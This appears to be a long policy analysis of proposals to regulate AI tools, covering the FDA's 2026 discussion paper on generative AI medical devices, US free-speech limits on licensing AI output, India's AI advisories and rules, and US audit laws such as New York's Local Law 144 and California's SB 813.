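On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, its fullest account so far of how it might review generative AI. It is a discussion paper, not guidance or even draft guidance. It changes no policy, sets no evidence requirements and leaves open whether the FDA has the legal power to do what the paper discusses. The FDA asked for comments by 19 October. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy could be months or years away, since the FDA's first discussion paper on AI devices came out in 2019 and the main guidance followed years later.

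The range of possible questions and answers may be too large for the FDA to test. According to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, the agency proposes adapting the way doctors are trained and assessed. A medical board can't examine a candidate on every patient the candidate will ever meet, so it tests general competence, and supervisors then watch the new doctor at work.

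How much testing a device needs would depend on its place on a grid, with one axis for how much the software does by itself and the other for how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. The software may give information without directing the patient, direct the patient to do something, act under a clinician's supervision, or act alone. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) gives the paper's example of two prescribing systems. Prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat is less risky than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, even if the software acts with equal independence in both.

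Some advice ranks as dangerous on the grid even when the software takes no action. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that advice on adjusting insulin ranks high, and that adding "talk to your doctor" does not make a directive answer less directive. The FDA is also considering a higher rating for tools that patients use directly, because patients are less able to spot a mistake. The same reasoning applies to news, where a note at the bottom of an article that AI can make mistakes doesn't help a reader who can't check the story against the police log.

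Covington points out that the paper doesn't explain how the grid relates to Classes I to III or how much evidence each part would require. A company can therefore place its product on the grid without knowing what to submit.

### Ten elements and five kinds of confirmation

The proposed testing starts with benchmarking, in which testers run large numbers of prepared cases without involving patients. The paper lists ten elements, and the FDA would expect a company to use those relevant to its device.

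| Group | Element | What testers might look for |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising danger | Sends a patient to emergency care in time, but not needlessly |
| Safety | Staying within its purpose | Resists manipulation without refusing proper requests |
| Safety | Handling uncertainty | Defers to a clinician when evidence is disputed or out of date |
| Clinical proficiency | Medical knowledge | Follows current guidelines and catches drug interactions |
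| Clinical proficiency | Gathering information | Asks follow-up questions before settling on an explanation |
| Clinical proficiency | Calculation | Adjusts doses for weight and kidney function, converts units correctly |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Uses language the patient understands and does not coerce |
| Generalisability | Consistency | Gives equivalent answers to repeated and reworded questions |
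| Generalisability | Performance across groups | Works for people with different accents, dialects and levels of literacy |
| Agentic conduct | Acting in several steps | Notices when a tool fails and asks a person before doing something irreversible |

Testers would examine the finished device as people will use it. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, explains that instructions, data sources, filters and the interface can all affect performance, so good results for the underlying model would not be enough. China's standard does nearly the opposite, applying its 90% pass mark to the model's raw output. The FDA's approach better reflects what users will experience, but it requires separate tests for every device, even when many are built on the same model.

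Much of the list could also be used to test an article generator. An inspector could run one police log ten times to see whether any draft describes the shopkeeper as a suspect, hide a malicious instruction in another log, and check that the draft includes a note when a log is unclear.

After benchmarking, the company would have to confirm that the device works in something closer to real use. The paper describes five ways to do this, in rising order of rigour:

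- Run the device on records of real patients' past questions or cases.
- Let it run alongside normal care while keeping its answers from influencing treatment, an arrangement called shadow deployment.
- Have trained actors play patients.
- Ask clinicians to judge its handling of real cases.
- Follow patients in a prospective study, which could be a randomised trial.

Riskier devices would need stronger confirmation, and many devices might not need a prospective study. Shadow deployment would be easy for the news site. It could generate articles every night for a month without posting them, and have an editor compare them with the logs. At 50 articles a day, that would give 1,500 examples from the site's own sources, including the oddly formatted logs that a tidy test set tends to leave out.

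The FDA also has to decide what to compare a device with. The paper suggests a panel of experts, a typical clinician or, in some cases, the care the patient would have had without the device. This choice can determine whether the device passes. A news generator that makes one serious error in 200 council reports does worse than a careful reporter, but in a town where no reporter attends council meetings, the alternative is no report. I would still hold it to a stricter standard for crime stories, because errors harm the people named in them, who get little of the benefit.

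### Who would set and mark the exam

Independent examiners could play a larger part here than in most device reviews today. The FDA asks whether qualified third parties could keep secret test sets, run some of the tests or judge the answers. Secret tests would make it harder for companies to train a model on the test questions, and shared tests would let reviewers compare competing devices. In China, by contrast, each provider writes its own question bank.

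The examiner might be a language model too. Innolitics quotes the FDA as saying that its independence requirements would "still be applicable when the expert adjudicator is itself an LLM". A model could mark thousands of answers much more cheaply, but one with the same weaknesses as the device could miss the device's mistakes, so people would have to re-mark a sample.

Setting the pass mark is the harder problem. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, criticizes the paper for not discussing how companies should derive acceptance criteria for software whose answers vary, and thinks this question should have come before the discussion of tests. Lenz is right that it matters more than the new terminology. The paper's question about how large the samples should be is difficult to answer without knowing what rate of dangerous answers would be acceptable.

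### When the supplier changes the model

A company that builds a medical chatbot may rent its model from a large developer, which can update the model without the company's permission. The FDA asks how device makers should detect such updates and which ones should need FDA approval. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes options ranging from a note in the company's own quality records to FDA authorisation before the change takes effect. Change plans could cover some updates that fall between these two options.

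A contract can require the language model's developer to give notice of changes or to keep an old version running. The device maker can also run a fixed set of tests every night, as Innolitics proposed to the FDA in 2024. These tests would catch a model that suddenly gets units wrong, but they could miss a small rise in a rare error for weeks, so relying on them instead of notice from the developer would be risky.

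The paper also suggests a voluntary master file for model developers. The developer would give the FDA confidential information about a model's design, training data, known medical failures and safeguards, and would commit to announcing updates. With the developer's permission, device makers could refer to the file in their own applications. A lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive compares this to a capsule maker showing its recipe to the FDA but not to the drug company. Having a file would not mean the model was approved for any medical use, as Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes, and each device maker would still have to prove its own product safe and effective.

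A commitment to announce updates would guard against unannounced changes like the one Kingspan made to K15. But the FDA concedes that model developers have "limited incentive to disclose", and medical customers may be a small part of a large developer's business. If the file stays voluntary, the FDA could encourage developers to submit one by reviewing devices faster when they use a model with a good file. Device makers would then have a reason to choose developers who submit one.

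### Less proof before sale, more monitoring afterwards

The most consequential question is whether the FDA should sometimes accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterward. Companies would repeat the benchmarks periodically and after major changes, have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and check whether performance declines.

Innolitics strongly favours this trade. It argues that a pre-market study covers one version of a product and one group of patients, while monitoring continues as both change and catches failures nobody predicted. It also notes that paying for a study before earning any revenue can bankrupt a company. Innolitics sells help with this kind of work, but its argument is a good one for software that will change soon after its study ends.

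The main drawback of leaving checks until after release is the risk to the first patients. Suppose a device holds 10,000 conversations a day and gives dangerous advice in one of every 1,000. If clinicians read 100 random conversations a day, they will take about ten days on average to find a dangerous one, and about 100 will have occurred by then. A pre-market test with 3,000 realistic conversations would have turned up about three without harming anyone. Waiting makes more sense when a clinician will catch mistakes or patients can easily recover from them than it does for stroke treatment.

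Monitoring also has to continue after the company has its approval. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, welcomed the FDA's attention to monitoring but told MedTech Dive that current standards are too loose and that vendors don't always keep their products working well. Lenz adds that the FDA has offered a similar trade for other devices on paper but has been reluctant to make it in practice. I think that reluctance is sensible unless the FDA can quickly suspend a device whose results get worse.

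The FDA's TEMPO pilot exempts participating companies from pre-market authorisation while they collect data from real use. One participant, Limbic, uses an AI voice agent to provide cognitive behavioural therapy over the phone. The pilot could show whether monitoring finds problems early enough, if the FDA publishes the failures too.

### An FDA for AI in general

Some researchers want to extend this kind of review beyond medicine. In *Safe before sale* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, proposed FDA-style oversight of foundation models, with approval gates at which developers would have to show that their models were safe. The AI Now Institute, an American research group often critical of the technology industry, was more cautious in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024). It valued the FDA's power to keep products off the market but did not treat the agency as a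 template.

The best argument for copying the FDA is that companies produce evidence when they can't sell without it. They may also design safer products. Innolitics thinks UpDoc was able to use the 510(k) route because its language model had a narrow role, so the rules gave the company a good reason to keep the model out of dosing. A company facing only the risk of a lawsuit might have given the model a wider role.

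But the FDA starts from a product's intended use, and a general writing tool doesn't have one in any useful sense. According to the discussion paper, the FDA "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices". An app sold for adjusting insulin is a device. MedTech Dive reports that general chatbots that people ask for medical advice are currently outside the FDA's oversight, even though their answers are far less restricted. A lawyer told MedTech Dive that most generative health tools were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", for example by doing administrative work.

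Reviewers need to know a device's intended use at nearly every step. They choose UpDoc's tests from the tasks involved in managing insulin, judge its risk by what a wrong dose would do, and compare it with another insulin calculator. Knowing the intended use also lets them recognise type 1 diabetes as a new use. A general tool may write both birthday poems and crime reports, so it has no single place on the risk grid and no obvious predicate. FDA slides list the difficulty of defining intended use among the challenges of generative devices, even though those devices have a medical purpose.

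Effectiveness is also harder to define outside medicine. The FDA can accept a device with serious risks if it helps patients enough. An equivalent agency for writing tools would have to decide what each tool, such as a horoscope generator, is supposed to achieve and whether it does so.

A regulator could avoid part of this problem by testing general models only for particular dangers. It can check whether a model gives usable instructions for making a nerve agent without knowing what customers will use the model for. The Ada Lovelace Institute's proposal is most convincing in this form. But such a test would be much narrower than FDA approval, and it would not check whether the model can tell a victim from a suspect.

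The other option is to review specific tools. A generator sold for writing local news from police logs has a clear enough purpose to test, and a regulator could exempt match reports while requiring evidence for crime stories. The maker might then call the product a general writing assistant. The regulator could judge it by how people use it, as the FDA proposes to do for medical chatbots. But if our news site had connected an ordinary chatbot to its police logs, the site would have created the risky use, and the regulator would have to review the site.

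There could be many such sites. The FDA's list has grown to about 1,600 AI devices in 31 years, while Chinese officials acted against more than 14,000 AI products in about three months of 2026. An agency working at the FDA's pace would have to leave most writing tools unreviewed, and it would need a rule for choosing which ones to review.

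## Film licensing, India's 2024 advisory and free speech law

Even an agency with enough staff to review every writing tool might have no legal power to hold one back. Customers can eat elsewhere when a health inspector closes a dirty kitchen, but when an official refuses a permit for a tool that produces articles or films, the public loses that work and can't judge whether the refusal was right, because nobody has seen it. The official may also have a stake in the decision, which a health inspector rarely does, because a government that licenses news generators will eventually have to decide whether to approve one that criticises it.

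A prior restraint is a legal bar on expression before publication, as opposed to a penalty afterwards. Such controls have long covered tools as well as their products: England licensed both printers and books until 1695. American courts are unusually hostile to prior restraints because the First Amendment protects freedom of speech and of the press from the government. But they have accepted advance licensing of films, on conditions that help predict how they would treat a compulsory certificate for AI tools.

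### Maryland's film board

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) describes one such licensing system. Nobody in Maryland could sell, rent out or show a film until the State Board of Censors had examined and licensed it, for a fee. The Board had to license films that were "moral and proper" and refuse any that were obscene or that, in its judgment, tended to corrupt morals or incite crime. Newsreels, the closest equivalent in a 1960s cinema to our local news site, were exempt.

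The Board had no deadline for its decisions. After a refusal, an exhibitor could ask the Board to review the film again and then appeal through two levels of court, but could not show the film in the meantime. In the one reported case that gave the times involved, the first court ruling took four months and the film was finally cleared after six. Maryland's highest court had overturned the Board in every reported case. This suggests that some lawful films went unshown because nobody appealed, but it doesn't show how often the Board was wrong, because exhibitors with weak cases had little reason to appeal.

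In 1962, Baltimore theatre owner Ronald Freedman and the distributor Times Film set out to test Maryland's film licensing law, according to the Free Speech Center's *Freedman v. Maryland*. Freedman showed *Revenge at Daybreak*, a French film about the Irish revolution of 1916, without submitting it to the state licensing board. Maryland prosecuted and convicted him, though it conceded that the board would have licensed the film. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction in March 1965.

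The Court let Freedman challenge the whole scheme even though he had never applied for a licence. It did not forbid film licensing, and in 1961 it had upheld a requirement in Chicago that exhibitors submit films in advance. Instead it required three safeguards:

- The censor must prove that the film falls outside the protection of the First Amendment.
- Within a brief, fixed period, the censor must either license the film or go to court to stop it. Any restraint before the court's final decision may only preserve the status quo, for as short a time as possible.
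- The courts must reach a final decision promptly.

The Court pointed to a New York procedure for obscene books as a model. Under that procedure, a judge held a hearing one day after the two sides had set out their positions and ruled within two days of the hearing. Justices Douglas and Black wanted to end film censorship altogether.

### A certificate for the article generator

Suppose Maryland now required a certificate for every article generator, and the state's board refused to certify a local news site's generator because 3 of its 300 test drafts falsely accused someone of a crime.

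The first safeguard would reverse the usual burden of proof in product approval. UpDoc had to satisfy the FDA that its insulin app was fit for sale, but the Maryland board would have to prove to a court that the generator's articles were unprotected. The board might be able to prove this for the three false accusations, since defamation is an exception to First Amendment protection. But the other 297 drafts were ordinary crime reports, and refusing the certificate would suppress articles like those as well. The board also could not show the court the articles it wanted to stop, because the generator had not written them yet.

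Most approval agencies' timetables would fail the second safeguard. In *Teitel Film Corp. v. Cusack* (1968), the U.S. Supreme Court held that 50 to 57 days was too long for Chicago's officials to take before going to court over a film. The FDA's review of UpDoc took longer than that, as do the average filing in Beijing and the typical approval of a new tower in England. The status quo is also less clear for a generator than for a film. A film that nobody has shown would stay unshown, but a generator that already publishes every night would presumably keep running its old version while the board reviews the new one. That is sensible unless the new version fixes a fault in the old one.

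Prompt judicial review would be difficult too. A judge can watch a disputed film in an evening, but to review the board's refusal, the judge would have to decide whether 300 drafts were enough, whether the test logs resembled real ones, and who was right about the ambiguous drafts. The site might replace its model before the judge ruled. Small sites would seldom go to court at all. The justices in *Freedman* worried that an exhibitor's stake in any one film could be too small to justify a long lawsuit. A news site could likewise switch to a generator that already had a certificate instead of suing. The board's refusal would then be final in practice, which is what the safeguards are supposed to prevent.

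Film is probably the comparison that most favours certification. The Court accepted advance submission of films partly because they differ from other forms of expression, and it noted that distributors schedule them well before they open. A report on last night's council meeting can't wait that long, and American courts have been even less willing to accept licensing of the press.

Courts are less strict about permits that have nothing to do with content. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court allowed a city to require permits for large events in its parks without *Freedman*'s safeguards, because the city could refuse them only for reasons such as a double booking or unpaid damage from an earlier event. Courts might treat a certificate limited to data security the same way, but probably not one that depends on what inspectors think of the drafts.

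A voluntary label like Fairly Trained's avoids the First Amendment objection because the amendment restrains the government, not private certifiers. The objection would apply if a state made the label compulsory.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

All of this assumes that a generator's output counts as speech. If it doesn't, a state could license generators much as it licenses kitchens.

A federal court in Florida declined to answer the question in 2025. Megan Garcia had sued Character Technologies after her teenage son killed himself. He had been talking to one of the company's chatbots, modelled on a character from *Game of Thrones*. Her claims included product liability and wrongful death, and the company asked the court to dismiss them on First Amendment grounds, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025).

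On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let the main claims proceed. She wrote that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech", as quoted in midwesterncitizen's *When Chatbots Talk*. But she also found that the company could invoke its users' right to receive the chatbot's "speech", according to a news report on the Free Speech Center website. The title of Akin Gump's summary therefore goes further than the order. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman emphasizes that the judge was not prepared to call the output speech "at this stage".

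The case settled before she had to say more (Lyons 2026, *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*). *Walters v. OpenAI*, which a Georgia court decided the same month, is closer to the shopkeeper's situation. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement, and Walters sued for defamation and lost. *The Listener's First Amendment* points out that the court applied the actual-malice standard, a constitutional rule that protects publishers who make honest mistakes about public figures. In effect, the court treated the chatbot's output as something that can defame a person, without ruling on whether it was speech.

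The Columbia Journalism Review wrote after the *Garcia* settlement that courts had still not given definitive guidance. A lawsuit over ChatGPT's alleged role in a mass shooting at a university was then in its early stages, and the defence there also relies on speech rights.

### For and against treating output as speech

*AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026) bases the case for protecting AI output on two existing doctrines. Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source, and publishers have a right to editorial control, which the Supreme Court confirmed for social media platforms in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). AI companies arguably exercise such control when they select training data and decide what a model should refuse. EFF, a digital rights group, warns that if output had no protection, the government could ban chatbots that criticise the administration. This fear is plausible,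 since China's filing standard already makes companies test for harm to the national image.

FIRE, a free speech organisation, argues that the *Garcia* order breaks with a tradition of extending the First Amendment to new media, though that extension has sometimes been slow. In 1915 the Supreme Court described showing films as purely a business and let states license it. The Court did not accept that films were protected expression until 1952, so boards like Maryland's had decades to establish themselves.

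However, it is doubtful whether a company exercises editorial judgment over sentences it neither wrote nor predicted. Justice Barrett raised this doubt in *Moody*, and the *Garcia* order relied on her opinion. Garcia's lawyers also cited a 1983 appeals case about Blackie, a "talking cat" whose owners charged people to hear it. The court upheld the city of Augusta's demand for a business licence and remarked that a cat was not a person with constitutional rights. The case offers only limited support for certification, because Augusta's licence did not involve reviewing speech in advance.

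A more serious argument is that a chatbot is a product, and that the law can require its maker to design it safely without punishing any opinion. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* describes a Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act, that would apply product liability law to AI systems. Character Technologies replied in *Garcia* that such liability would still penalise expression and violate the rights of millions of users, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*.

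The product argument works best when an inspector can test a tool without judging what it says, for example by checking whether an app leaks private conversations or whether a stranger can rewrite its instructions. The argument is much weaker when the "design" fault is in the words themselves. If a generator too often calls victims suspects, an inspector can find that fault only by reading its articles and deciding which are false.

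The claim that machine output is nobody's speech seems the weaker of the two arguments for licensing, because readers' right to receive information doesn't depend on who wrote it. It is weaker still for our news site, which chooses the subjects, sets the instructions and publishes the results under its own name. A newspaper that prints a wire report has published it, though its staff didn't write it. A chatbot company has made fewer such choices if its customers are the first to see each answer.

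The shopkeeper could still sue even if AI output were protected speech. AEI's *AI Speech Is Protected but Not Immune from Liability* lists defamation, incitement, true threats and obscenity among the kinds of speech the law may still punish. American law therefore pushes governments towards penalties after publication rather than permits before it. This applies even to small losses spread over many readers, where Shavell's tests suggest that lawsuits work badly.

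### India's permission requirement

India briefly asked for permits for some AI tools. On 1 March, its electronics and IT ministry (MeitY) issued an advisory, *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024), that allowed platforms to offer Indian users "under-testing / unreliable" AI models only with the "explicit permission of the Government of India". Platforms also had to label the output as possibly unreliable, keep their AI systems from showing bias or threatening elections, and report within 15 days on what they had done.

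The advisory did not define "unreliable", and every language model is unreliable to some degree. It also did not name an office to apply to, a test to pass or a deadline for an answer. A company could not have worked out whether it needed permission or how to get it. Maryland's film board at least had a written standard and an appeal procedure.

The order came as national elections approached and after a journalist asked Google's Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist, according to the Internet Governance Project's *Unpacking India's New AI Advisory* (2024). Because the order did not define unreliability, officials could easily have treated an embarrassing answer as an unreliable one.

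Start-ups objected to the advisory at once. Aravind Srinivas, head of the AI search company Perplexity, called it a "bad move by India", as IPRMENTLAW reported. The Quint's *Is the Govt's AI Advisory an Attempt To Manipulate Information* questioned whether it was legal. According to IAPP's *India's foray into regulating AI*, advisories are not binding rules under Indian law, although this one threatened prosecution for breaches of the laws it cited.

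On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory and dropped the permission requirement. Companies still had to label AI-generated content and warn users that output might be wrong, according to LatestLY's *Govt Removes Permit Requirement for Untested AI Models*. The ministry reportedly sent the new version to eight of the largest platforms, including Google, Microsoft and WhatsApp (Mondaq's *AI in the Spotlight*).

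Nachiappan (2024), in *India's Nimble AI Approach*, takes the reversal as a sign of the government's agility. It looks at least as much like a sign that officials issued the rule before working out how to run it. Two weeks is too short to show whether a permit system would have reduced harm, but the episode shows how quickly an undefined one can lose support.

### India's rules in 2026

India now regulates synthetic media mainly through labels and removal, under rules that took effect on 20 February 2026 (SCC Online, 2026). A company whose tool generates realistic images, audio or video of people or events must try to block unlawful material, including false depictions of real people that could deceive. It must put a visible label on other realistic images and video, add a spoken notice before audio, and embed permanent identifying data where technically feasible.

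Before an upload goes live, the largest social media platforms must also ask the user whether it is synthetic, take reasonable steps to check the answer, and label the upload if it is. India has therefore given up on a permit for the tool but requires a check on each item before publication. A private company carries out this check, which is narrower than a film board's because it concerns only how the item was made.

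Mondaq's *MeitY Notifies the IT Amendment Rules 2026* explains that text-only content falls outside the definition. The news site's fraud article would need no label, but the tool should refuse to make a realistic fake video of the shopkeeper's arrest.

The same amendment cut the time platforms have to remove unlawful content from 36 hours to three after a court order or government notice. Human Rights Watch's *Proposed Rules to Expand Online Censorship* (2026) criticises the direction of these changes. A platform with three hours to assess a defamation notice will probably remove the item before working out whether the notice is justified. The rule avoids a prior restraint, but a wrongly removed news story may be worthless by the time anyone restores it.

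A permission requirement could also come back. MeitY's *Inviting feedback/comments of stakeholders on the Draft amendments* (2026), published on 30 March, proposed requiring platforms to comply with the ministry's advisories and directions or risk losing safe harbour, their legal immunity for what users post. Until then, platforms could contest advisories or delay acting on them without losing that immunity, according to ThePrint's *Comply or lose safe harbour* (2026). In August, an official said the ministry might bring this rule into force separately, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026). Such a rule would make a letter like the one of 1 March 2024 much harder to ignore.

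Some Indian politicians have considered licensing people instead of tools. A parliamentary committee suggested studying whether AI content creators should need a licence, according to PRS Legislative Research's *Review of Mechanism to Curb Fake News*. The Week (2026) reported in August that the ministry responded by describing plans for labels and metadata and noting that the law defines offences the same way for AI-generated and user-generated content.

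### Requirements a court might accept

A code for AI tools can contain very different requirements, and American courts would probably not treat them alike. The ratings below apply to a certificate that a maker must obtain before release. They are predictions, because the main precedents concern films, parks and lawsuits over chatbots.

| Requirement | Legal risk in the United States | Main reason |
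|---|---|---|
| Protect users' data and resist break-ins | Low | The inspector does not judge what the tool produces |
| Keep records of versions, tests and data licences | Low | The duty concerns the company's conduct, though public disclosure could raise more objections |
| Mark output as AI-generated | Low to moderate | Courts treat forced statements as a speech issue, but accept short factual ones in commerce more readily |
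| Block defamation, threats and obscenity | Moderate to high | The law can punish these afterwards, but a filter also blocks lawful material that resembles them |
| Keep false statements below a set rate | High | Officials must decide what is true, and a refusal also stops accurate articles |
| Avoid political bias or harm to the nation's image | Very high | Officials would be choosing between viewpoints |

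Even a requirement with almost universal support can be vulnerable to a free speech challenge. AEI notes that existing doctrine protects computer-generated child pornography unless it is obscene, although AEI argues that the Supreme Court should reconsider.

The legally safest requirements would do little for the shopkeeper. An accuracy test would do much more, but a state that made passing it a condition of release would risk a lawsuit. The state would have a stronger legal position if it used the test to award a voluntary certificate, or required sites to publish their error rates and let readers decide, though mandatory disclosure can also be challenged in court. The federal government has not asked for a stronger power, and a June 2026 order on AI disclaims any licensing requirement.

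India's constitution allows "reasonable restrictions" on speech for listed purposes, such as public order and decency. The Supreme Court upheld film censorship in *K. A. Abbas v. Union of India* (1970), and films still need a certificate before they open in cinemas. A permit law for AI video tools, with clear criteria and a right of appeal, would have a better chance of surviving a court challenge in India than in the United States. The 2024 advisory had no clear criteria or right of appeal, and Parliament had not voted on it.

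China's code puts political content first, and a company that objects is unlikely to persuade a court to remove it. A developer that sells the same generator in China and Maryland may have to pass a political test before launching in China, but could probably get a court to strike down the same test in Maryland.

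## American audit laws, from hiring tools to AI models

American lawmakers have mostly avoided permits for AI and turned to audits instead. An auditor can report that a tool is bad without having the power to block it, so courts are less likely to treat an audit law as a prior restraint. But a company may be free to ignore the report, or never to order one. New York City has required audits of hiring software since 2023 and has struggled even to determine which employers need them.

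### Local Law 144

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. It covers software that substantially helps an employer decide whom to hire or promote. An employer may not use such a tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and give candidates at least ten business days' notice before using the tool. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one.

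The employer or the tool's vendor chooses and pays the auditor, who must not have helped build or sell the tool. No city official reviews the results before the employer starts using the tool, so the law requires an outside audit but not pre-market approval.

Most of the check is arithmetic. For each group of applicants, the auditor works out the selection rate, which is the share of the group that the tool moves forward. The auditor then divides that rate by the rate of the most successful group to get the impact ratio. Suppose a tool screens 400 people:

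| Group | Applicants | Moved forward | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 100 | 50 | 50% | 1.00 |
| White women | 100 | 45 | 45% | 0.90 |
| Black men | 100 | 45 | 45% | 0.90 |
| Black women | 100 | 32 | 32% | 0.64 |

American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The ratio here would be 0.81 if the auditor compared only women with men, or only Black applicants with white ones. It falls below 0.8 only when the auditor combines sex and race, as the city's rules require.

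But Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish the 0.64 and keep using the tool. Other laws still forbid discrimination, and a rejected applicant could cite the figure in court. The Center for Democracy and Technology (2025), or CDT, notes that checking a system against a defined metric can be a good way to trigger repairs or control access to a market. Local Law 144 defines a metric but does not use it for either purpose.

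The ratio also doesn't measure whether the tool picks good employees. Software that chose applicants by lottery would score close to 1 for every group. An auditor could test our local news site's article generator in the same way, by checking whether it misreports victims as suspects more often when their names are common in one ethnic group, but a generator that made this mistake equally often for every group would get a perfect score.

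The ratios are also unstable when few people apply. If only ten Black women had applied in the example, one more success among them would have raised their ratio by 0.2. An employer that has never used a tool can rely on an audit of other employers' applicants. This helps with sample size, but those applicants may differ from its own, and the other employers may have set the tool up differently.

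### Eighteen audits among 391 employers

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues reported that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

The study can't show that about 95% of these employers were breaking the law. Some may not have used hiring software at all. Others may have decided that theirs fell outside the law, because the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other factors. An employer can say that its recruiters treat the score as one consideration among several, and an outsider has no easy way to check. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which a missing audit doesn't show whether the employer needed one.

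Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been that even-handed, but an employer with a bad result had a good reason to decide that the law did not apply to it. The published results are therefore a poor guide to hiring tools in general.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's enforcement. The department had received only two complaints in two years. It had looked at 32 companies and found one that was not complying. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and three quarters went to the wrong place.

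Complaints are a weak basis for enforcing this kind of law, since applicants who never received a notice may not know that software rejected them. Someone who reads a false article at least has the article to complain about. But the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) describes the New York law as apparently too narrow to change employers' behavior much, and that criticism would apply to publishing too. If a similar law covered only generators that publish "without substantial human review", our news site would argue that it was exempt because an editor reads some of the drafts.

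The law did create paid work for AI auditors. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) cites the audit firm BABL AI's work on hiring tools as an example of existing AI assurance, but finds the field fragmented and its efforts largely ad hoc. California has tried to organise AI auditors before requiring anyone to hire them.

### SB 813 before and after

An earlier version of California's SB 813, analysed by the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2025), would have had the Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI models and applications. Certification would have given a product's maker civil immunity for harm the product caused. This would have removed the lawsuits that, in Shavell's analysis, make a modest safety standard acceptable. If an article from a certified generator had accused the shopkeeper of fraud, the shopkeeper would have had no claim against the generator's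 maker.

By June 2026 the immunity was gone. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026) describes a draft that would have set up a seven-member state commission, including two members from AI businesses, an academic, and the Attorney General or a representative. The commission would have written a minimum standard for whether a system complied with state law and an advanced standard for whether it was substantially safer than the minimum required.

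Governor Gavin Newsom signed a third version on 9 September 2026, with neither the commission nor the two standards. The enacted text, which appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires California's Government Operations Agency to develop criteria and other requirements for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs) by 1 January 2028, as well as procedures for suspending them or ending their designation. The text would let the agency publish its criteria on that day and designate the first IVO months later, although *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) gives the same date as the deadline for the state to certify IVOs.

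To decide whether an auditor qualifies, the agency must consider at least four things:

- It can assess the risks of an AI system and identify suitable metrics and methods.
- It has staff with enough technical expertise.
- It manages its conflicts of interest.
- It is independent of the company it assesses, with no operational or management dependence on that company.

SB 813 is closer to accreditation than to certification, because the state will judge the auditors. It must also announce that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system. Working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies will help identify standards, but the law does not require the agency to set a pass mark for AI systems. CDT's Miranda Bogen told CIO Dive that safety audits work best with a defined set of expectations. On that view, the June draft was stronger, because under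 the final law two IVOs could test the same generator with different methods and reach different verdicts.

An IVO may accept payment at reasonable market rates from the company it assesses, as long as neither the payment nor its size depends on the result. The law doesn't create a central fund or assign auditors, so a company can presumably choose its own IVO and negotiate the price.

If a model developer pays an IVO $500,000 a year, a contract promising $100,000 more for a favourable report would break the rule. A flat fee would comply, but the IVO would know that it might lose the $500,000 next year if its report was harsh. California has banned only the most blatant form of the conflict of interest that the Gujarat experiment addressed. Its agency could go further, since the four considerations are a minimum. A requirement to repeat a random sample of each IVO's tests would be a sensible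 addition.

Each IVO must report every year on its standards, methods, governance and funding. It may redact trade secrets and security details if it explains the redactions and keeps the full version for five years. These reports could help a customer choose between auditors, but the law does not require the reports to name AI companies that did badly.

Companies don't have to hire an IVO, and the law expressly does not require an audit as a condition of developing, deploying or operating an AI system in California. A company is not liable merely because it fails to meet one of the law's standards. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed an identified standard is relevant but not conclusive. An English completion certificate has a similar status in a dispute over a tower.

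*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a release from the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes the framework as voluntary.

### Registered auditors in California, compulsory audits in Illinois

AB 1405, which Newsom signed the same day, is stricter with auditors than SB 813 is with AI companies. Neither law requires a company to have its AI audited, but AB 1405 sets up a state registry of auditors and, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, prohibits anyone who isn't registered from offering or conducting an AI audit. It also sets standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity.

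Registration's one clear use is to give the state a list of people to hold responsible when an audit turns out to be worthless. But it may keep out researchers who would audit an AI system without pay, if the state reads the term "AI audit" broadly.

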